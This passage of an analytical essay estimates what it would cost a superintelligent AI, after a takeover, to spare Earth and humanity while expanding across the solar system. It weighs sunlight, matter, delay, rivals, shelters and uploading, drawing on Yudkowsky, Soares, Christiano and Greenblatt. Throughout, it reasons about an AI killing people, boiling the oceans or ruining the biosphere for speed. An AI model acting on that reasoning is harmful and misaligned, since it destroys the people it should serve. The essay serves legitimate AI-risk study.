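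Earth would remain the main industrial site for a long time after that. A 500-tonne seed made up entirely of finished collectors near Mercury would generate about 390 megawatts. It would have to double 26 times to match an industry on Earth that used 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, near the runaway greenhouse limit. Earth's industry would reach that level in ten doublings. If both started together and doubled at the same rate, Earth's would stay larger for another 16 doublings after it had stopped growing. A 500,000-tonne seed would reduce those 16 doublings to six.

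Once the industry in space was larger, Mercury would probably supply most of the material for collectors. Asteroids would become more attractive as heat slowed the work on Mercury. The builder would dismantle Earth late, if at all. A swarm of 1 kg/m² collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would intercept all the sunlight using only 13 percent of Mercury's mass. The builder would need another use for matter, such as very cold computers or heavy shielding, before the rest of Earth was worth lifting.

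Even if Earth came late in the order, the builder could still reach it soon if demand for matter kept doubling. After Mercury was used up, 1.7 more doublings would use up Mars, the Moon and the asteroid belt. Another 2.5 would use up Venus, leaving Earth as the last rocky planet. At one doubling a year, this would take about four years from the end of Mercury. Waste heat would almost certainly prevent this pace.

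If a lunar industry could double faster than Earth's from the start, the builder would have reason to move most of its effort to the Moon before covering much of Earth.

### Late disassembly and early damage

A planet can lose its farms, forests and oceans while keeping nearly all its mass. Binder's largest solar power system, for example, would cover all of Earth's land with panels and need 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. At about 200 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper, that would mean mining roughly a trillion tonnes of rock, or 390 cubic kilometres, which is less than one part in five billion of Earth's mass.

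The builder would also have a reason to push past the runaway greenhouse limit, because a hotter Earth could support more factories and larger seeds while it was still the largest industrial site. A bare surface at 1,000 K could radiate 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, about ten doublings beyond the runaway limit. Sunlight falling on Earth could supply only the first three of those doublings, so the rest would need fusion or power from space. The surface would be uninhabitable for people throughout that range, even though the mantle and core would still be there.

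Mining Mercury could also harm Earth, even if Earth itself were not mined. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the swarm would block 1 percent of the Sun's light about four years before completion and half of it about eight months before, unless the builder left a gap for Earth. Losing 1 percent of its sunlight would cool Earth by nearly 2 K if nothing offset it, and losing half would freeze the surface.

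## What sparing Earth would cost an AI

An AI that kept Earth habitable while it built industry across the solar system would give up some matter, some sunlight and some time. These losses differ enormously in size, though people who argue over whether an AI would spare Earth often treat them as one small loss. For an AI with plans beyond the solar system, the delay would be by far the largest loss.

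### Matter

What Earth's matter is worth depends on how much else the AI could reach. Space is expanding faster and faster, so most of the galaxies that telescopes can see are already out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the limits. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that something leaving now at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. They contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average of half the Sun's mass. At the lower count, Earth's share of that matter is

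5.97 × 10²⁴ kg ÷ (10²¹ × 10³⁰ kg) = 6 × 10⁻²⁷

The lower count is safer, because 10²³ stars would have as much mass as Ord's total for everything in the region, including dark energy. If other stars have the Sun's composition, elements heavier than helium make up only about 1.3 percent of their mass, so Earth's share of the rock-forming elements is closer to 5 × 10⁻²⁵. Earth would matter far more to an AI that never left the solar system, since it has half of the rock and metal inside Jupiter's orbit.

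### Sunlight

Earth blocks a disc of radius R at a distance d from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that it catches is

πR²/4πd² = (6,371 km ÷ 299.2 million km)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth catches one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky (2024) uses the same figure in the MIRI essay for the share of sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a hole in a Dyson swarm for Earth. This is the minimum loss, because a simple hole would let out much more light than Earth catches.

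The Sun's whole disc has to stay visible from Earth, so a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 860,000 km across. The hole would take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area and let through the same share of the Sun's light, about 30,000 times what Earth needs. The AI could recover nearly all of the excess with a second set of collectors further out.

The hole in the swarm would also have to follow Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance overtake Earth every 116 days, so each one whose path crossed the line from Earth to the Sun would have to turn edge-on for up to six and a half hours as it passed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) mention this difficulty in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that the swarm's infrared radiation would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

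A complete swarm around the Sun eventually turns nearly all the light it catches into heat. If it radiated that heat evenly and left a hole for Earth's sunlight, Earth would receive up to 1,361 watts per square metre of infrared on top of its normal sunlight. An increase of about a tenth is enough to start a runaway greenhouse. Without the hole, the infrared might replace most of the lost warmth, but plants would still die without sunlight.

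### Time

Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now can reach galaxies that are at present up to 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting brings that boundary about one light year closer. Volume grows as the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is

3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly one part in 5 billion. Some forum estimates put it at half that. Ord describes the loss as about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Waiting a million years would lose only 0.02 percent of the total, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent.

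Slower spacecraft would lose about the same fraction of the matter they could reach for each year of delay, though at a tenth of the speed of light they could reach only a thousandth as much. All these figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, the limits Ord describes may not apply, and waiting could lose much less.

The table shows the AI's losses from sparing Earth on one scale. The figure for sunlight is based on the assumption that the AI needs the Sun's whole output for one year to launch its probes, so losing some of the light would delay the launch.

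| What the AI gives up | Share of reachable resources | Delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's matter | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1 nanosecond |
| The whole solar system, after the launch | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Earth's sunlight during the launch year | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.014 seconds |
| A simple hole in the swarm for that year | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 minutes |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 month |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 year |

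A patient AI that wanted to spread as far as possible would lose as much by never using Earth's matter as by being delayed a nanosecond. Once its probes had left, it would lose less by giving people the entire solar system than by being delayed one second. Almost all of the loss from sparing Earth would therefore come in the early years, when Earth has most of the factories.

### Whether Earth is on the critical path

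A project's critical path is the chain of steps that determines when the project finishes. Speeding up any other step doesn't make it finish sooner.

An AI sending probes to other galaxies would almost certainly not need Earth's mantle and core. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) cites an earlier calculation that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system. Mercury could supply the material for the solar collectors to power them. Waste heat limits how fast Earth could be taken apart, so probes that waited for this could leave 17,000 years late.

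The surface is different because growth would start there. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI could boil away Earth's oceans to cool its computers, and that sparing the planet would slow the AI down while galaxies move out of reach. Evaporating the oceans would absorb about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules, a year's waste heat from an industry using more than five million times as much power as humanity does now.

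An AI would gain less from burning Earth's living things. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, says from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, which is about right for land. Life on Earth amounts to roughly 10¹⁵ kg of dry matter, which would release about 2 × 10²² joules if burned. That energy would run today's civilisation for about 30 years, but an industry using energy at close to the runaway greenhouse limit would use it up in under two weeks.

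In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that energy was negligible compared with the time lost by keeping Earth livable. He guessed that this delay would be "more like a month than a year", and estimated that killing people would gain the AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources in total. By Ord's figures, that range is equivalent to a delay of between just under two days and five years.

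*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives similar estimates. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Avoiding catastrophic damage to Earth would cause a longer delay, but would probably still reduce eventual resources by less than a billionth. In the comments, Greenblatt put that longer delay at under three years and probably under one.

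These are guesses, but we can roughly check them using the growth rates discussed earlier. Keeping the warming to about 1 K would limit Earth's industry to five doublings, compared with about ten at the edge of a runaway greenhouse or 20 with a bare surface at 1,000 K. Suppose the AI always puts the same share of that industry into the seed it sends to space.

Stopping early then causes no delay if industry doubles as fast in space as on Earth. If it doubles monthly on Earth but yearly in space, each doubling that happens in space instead of on Earth adds 11 months. Stopping after five doublings instead of ten adds 55 months, or about 4.6 years, and stopping after five instead of 20 adds nearly 14 years.

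Greenblatt's estimate of under three years therefore depends on machines working almost as well in space as they do on Earth. Even the 14-year delay would reduce what the AI could reach by only about three billionths. But the delay would still give an AI in a hurry a reason to ruin Earth's surface, one unrelated to lifting the planet's material out of its gravity well.

### Why an AI might not pay a small price

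Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere. It would leave something alone only if taking it used more resources than it yielded, so the size of the rest of the universe gives it no reason to leave Earth alone.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with money. Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, could spare 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it, or $77, without noticing. That doesn't mean he will send $77 to a stranger who asks for it, because he would also need a motive. Yudkowsky concedes that Arnault might well spend the money on something he wanted.

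People might hope to work for the AI in exchange for sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would have to value what people made with the light more than anything it could make with the same light itself. The theory of comparative advantage shows that a weaker producer can still gain from trade, but it assumes that the producer goes on existing. When cars took over most of the work horses did, many horses were slaughtered because they were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

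Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to the energy that human bodies use. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, about two millionths of a billionth of the Sun's output. If crops stored 1 percent of the light they received as food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts of light, less than a two-thousandth of what reaches Earth. They argue that an AI would supply that light only if it cared more about feeding people than about anything else it could do with the energy.

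This reasoning is sound for an AI that doesn't care about people at all. It refutes the claim that Earth is safe simply because space is big, which was Yudkowsky's stated target, but it doesn't show that an AI would be this indifferent. Soares argues for that separately, on the grounds that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values in general.

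Soares gives another reason for an AI to kill people: they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Christiano replies that an advanced civilisation could make this very unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The safeguards would have to be reliable, since a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as five years' delay. Another commenter thought the AI could easily spare the resources, because several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

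Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves a civilisation's chance of success by one part in 5 billion. So an AI that thought living people had even that small a chance of being useful, for example as something to study or trade, would have a selfish reason to wait.

### What slight concern would have to mean

Christiano mainly objects that when the gain from killing people is so small, even a tiny preference for or against them would outweigh it. People spend more than a trillionth of their income, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on protecting nature, respecting gods they doubt exist and many other causes. He thinks AI training is messy enough that an AI could easily end up with some concern for the civilisation that made it. He also accepts that an AI might instead dislike people, or want Earth in particular as a data centre.

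Greenblatt builds on this argument and adds that others might compensate the AI for sparing people. These could be aliens it meets later, or distant civilisations it bargains with by predicting their behaviour, without communicating. In the original post, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent.

One reader objected that caring slightly about people is different from being willing to give up a small share of resources for them. If preserving Earth means giving up a billionth of 20 billion galaxies, the AI loses about 20 galaxies, each with tens of billions of stars. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. On this view, an AI that cares slightly about people would still take the galaxies, unless each extra galaxy is worth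 less to it than the last.

Greenblatt replied that caring slightly, in the post's sense, already means being willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. An AI that cared this much would still give up that share after learning that it was far richer than it had thought. Greenblatt accepted that an AI might instead put a fixed value on people, which the universe's resources would far outweigh. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people either. But people often care in other ways, and even those who try to do the most good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

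How long an AI would delay to spare Earth depends on whether it values humanity at a fixed amount or at a fixed share of its resources. With 10²¹ stars in reach, it would lose about 17 billion of them by waiting a month. An AI that valued humanity as much as one star would accept a delay of less than a thousandth of a second, while one willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had would accept five years.

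So Greenblatt and Christiano assume an AI whose concern for humans grows with its wealth, while their critics assume one that values each additional unit of matter as much as the last. Neither side has strong evidence, because nobody has observed a mind making choices on this scale. People's concern for others does grow with wealth, but one commenter attributed this to the human habit of ignoring very large numbers, and thought a superintelligence with that habit would be worse at many other things.

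The AI would also have to care about people in particular. If it gave 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources to each cause it cared about, it would run out after 2.2 billion causes, and there are far more possible causes than that. The best reason to expect it to care about people is that its training data is full of human writing, but that could just as easily make it care about something that only resembles people.

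Greenblatt became less hopeful during the discussion. In the post, Greenblatt estimated a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people after an AI takeover, and a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone. In a later comment, Greenblatt raised those estimates to about 35 percent for the death of more than half of humanity and 25 percent for something close to extinction. Greenblatt then saw about a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to give up a ten-billionth of its resources, the share it would lose by delaying six months.

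### Impatience and rivals

An AI would lose little from the delay only if it valued the distant future almost as much as the present. If it valued things 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, a year's delay would lose it 1 percent of the total value, 50 million times Ord's figure.

Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the cases in which slight concern wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI would place almost no value on galaxies millions of years away, or on most of Earth's interior, which takes thousands of years to remove. It would want Earth's surface, which gives the fastest growth now. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover somewhat less likely, since such an AI has less to gain from one and more reason to accept a deal with people.

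Even a patient AI would lose more by sparing Earth if it had rivals. If two AIs of equal size double their industries every month and one pauses for a month to protect people, the one that pauses ends up half the size of the other. With yearly doubling, it ends up about 6 percent smaller. Christiano notes that going a few days faster hardly increases the total available to all the AIs, but can greatly increase one AI's share. In 2023 he considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

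Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner would have no rival on Earth to race against and could wait, though it would still need a reason to. If there are several rivals, they could agree on limits, and Greenblatt considers this case dangerous only if they fail to coordinate.

Distant rivals matter less. If another civilisation began expanding at the same time from a billion light years away, and each side kept what it reached first, a year's delay would move the boundary between them by half a light year. With rivals at that distance on every side, the AI would lose about one part in 300 million of its territory, about 17 times the loss from the expansion of space.

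### Whether the gravity well protects Earth

Some people hope that an AI would leave Earth alone because asteroids contain the same minerals and are far easier to lift material from. Earth's deeper gravity well does give an AI a good reason to export material from other bodies first.

That reason weakens as energy becomes plentiful. Dismantling Earth would take 7.5 days of the Sun's output, compared with about one day if its matter were as easy to lift as Mercury's. Earth's stronger gravity therefore adds six and a half days of solar output to a job that would take centuries or millennia because of the need to shed waste heat.

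Escaping Earth's gravity takes 63 MJ/kg, which rules out only uses that return less energy than that. A collector built to the Mercury model's design and placed near Earth would return nearly 600 times as much over ten years. Ord mentions a much more valuable use, dropping matter into a black hole and collecting the light it gives off as it falls in. That could release 5.7 percent of the matter's mass as energy, or about 5 × 10⁹ MJ/kg, some 80 million times Earth's escape energy. The AI would still have to bring the matter and a black hole together.

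Earth's interior would be safe if the AI stopped needing more matter before it had used up the easier sources. Earth's gravity well would make it one of the last sources the AI would turn to, but the AI's limited demand would save it.

The large amount of energy needed to launch matter from Earth does not protect the surface, because industry there can use rock without launching it. The energy requirement even gives the AI a reason to use more of Earth's matter where it is.

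### Saving people without saving the planet

An AI could keep people alive on a ruined Earth. Greenblatt thinks that an AI with only a very slight motive to do so might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in shelters. It might also upload people, scanning their brains and running them as software, which Greenblatt thinks could take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. The AI would give up the most by preserving Earth itself, because that restricts industry for as long as the planet is the main industrial site.

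For shelters, the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough factories to build them, and then pause while people moved in. If each person needed ten tonnes of material, the shelters would take 80 billion tonnes. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, so producing that much material would take about 42 years at today's rate. After ten doublings of production capacity, it would take 15 days, which is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate of less than a month. Moving eight billion people in that time would be harder, unless the shelters were close to their homes.

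Commenters disagreed about whether an AI with a slight motive would choose shelters. One argued that an AI hoping to sell people to aliens would do better to store them as data, since some buyers might want a frozen copy and a stored copy could always be revived. Greenblatt thought an AI that cared at all would more naturally respect people's wishes, since keeping their bodies alive takes few extra resources. The post counts uploading as death if the person didn't consent and wouldn't accept it even after reflection, and Greenblatt agreed that a copy nobody ever runs is dead.

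Soares expected an AI that cared about something like people to probably replace them with an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival. But an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people would have to keep the oceans and forests working, which would delay it longer than putting eight billion humans in shelters.
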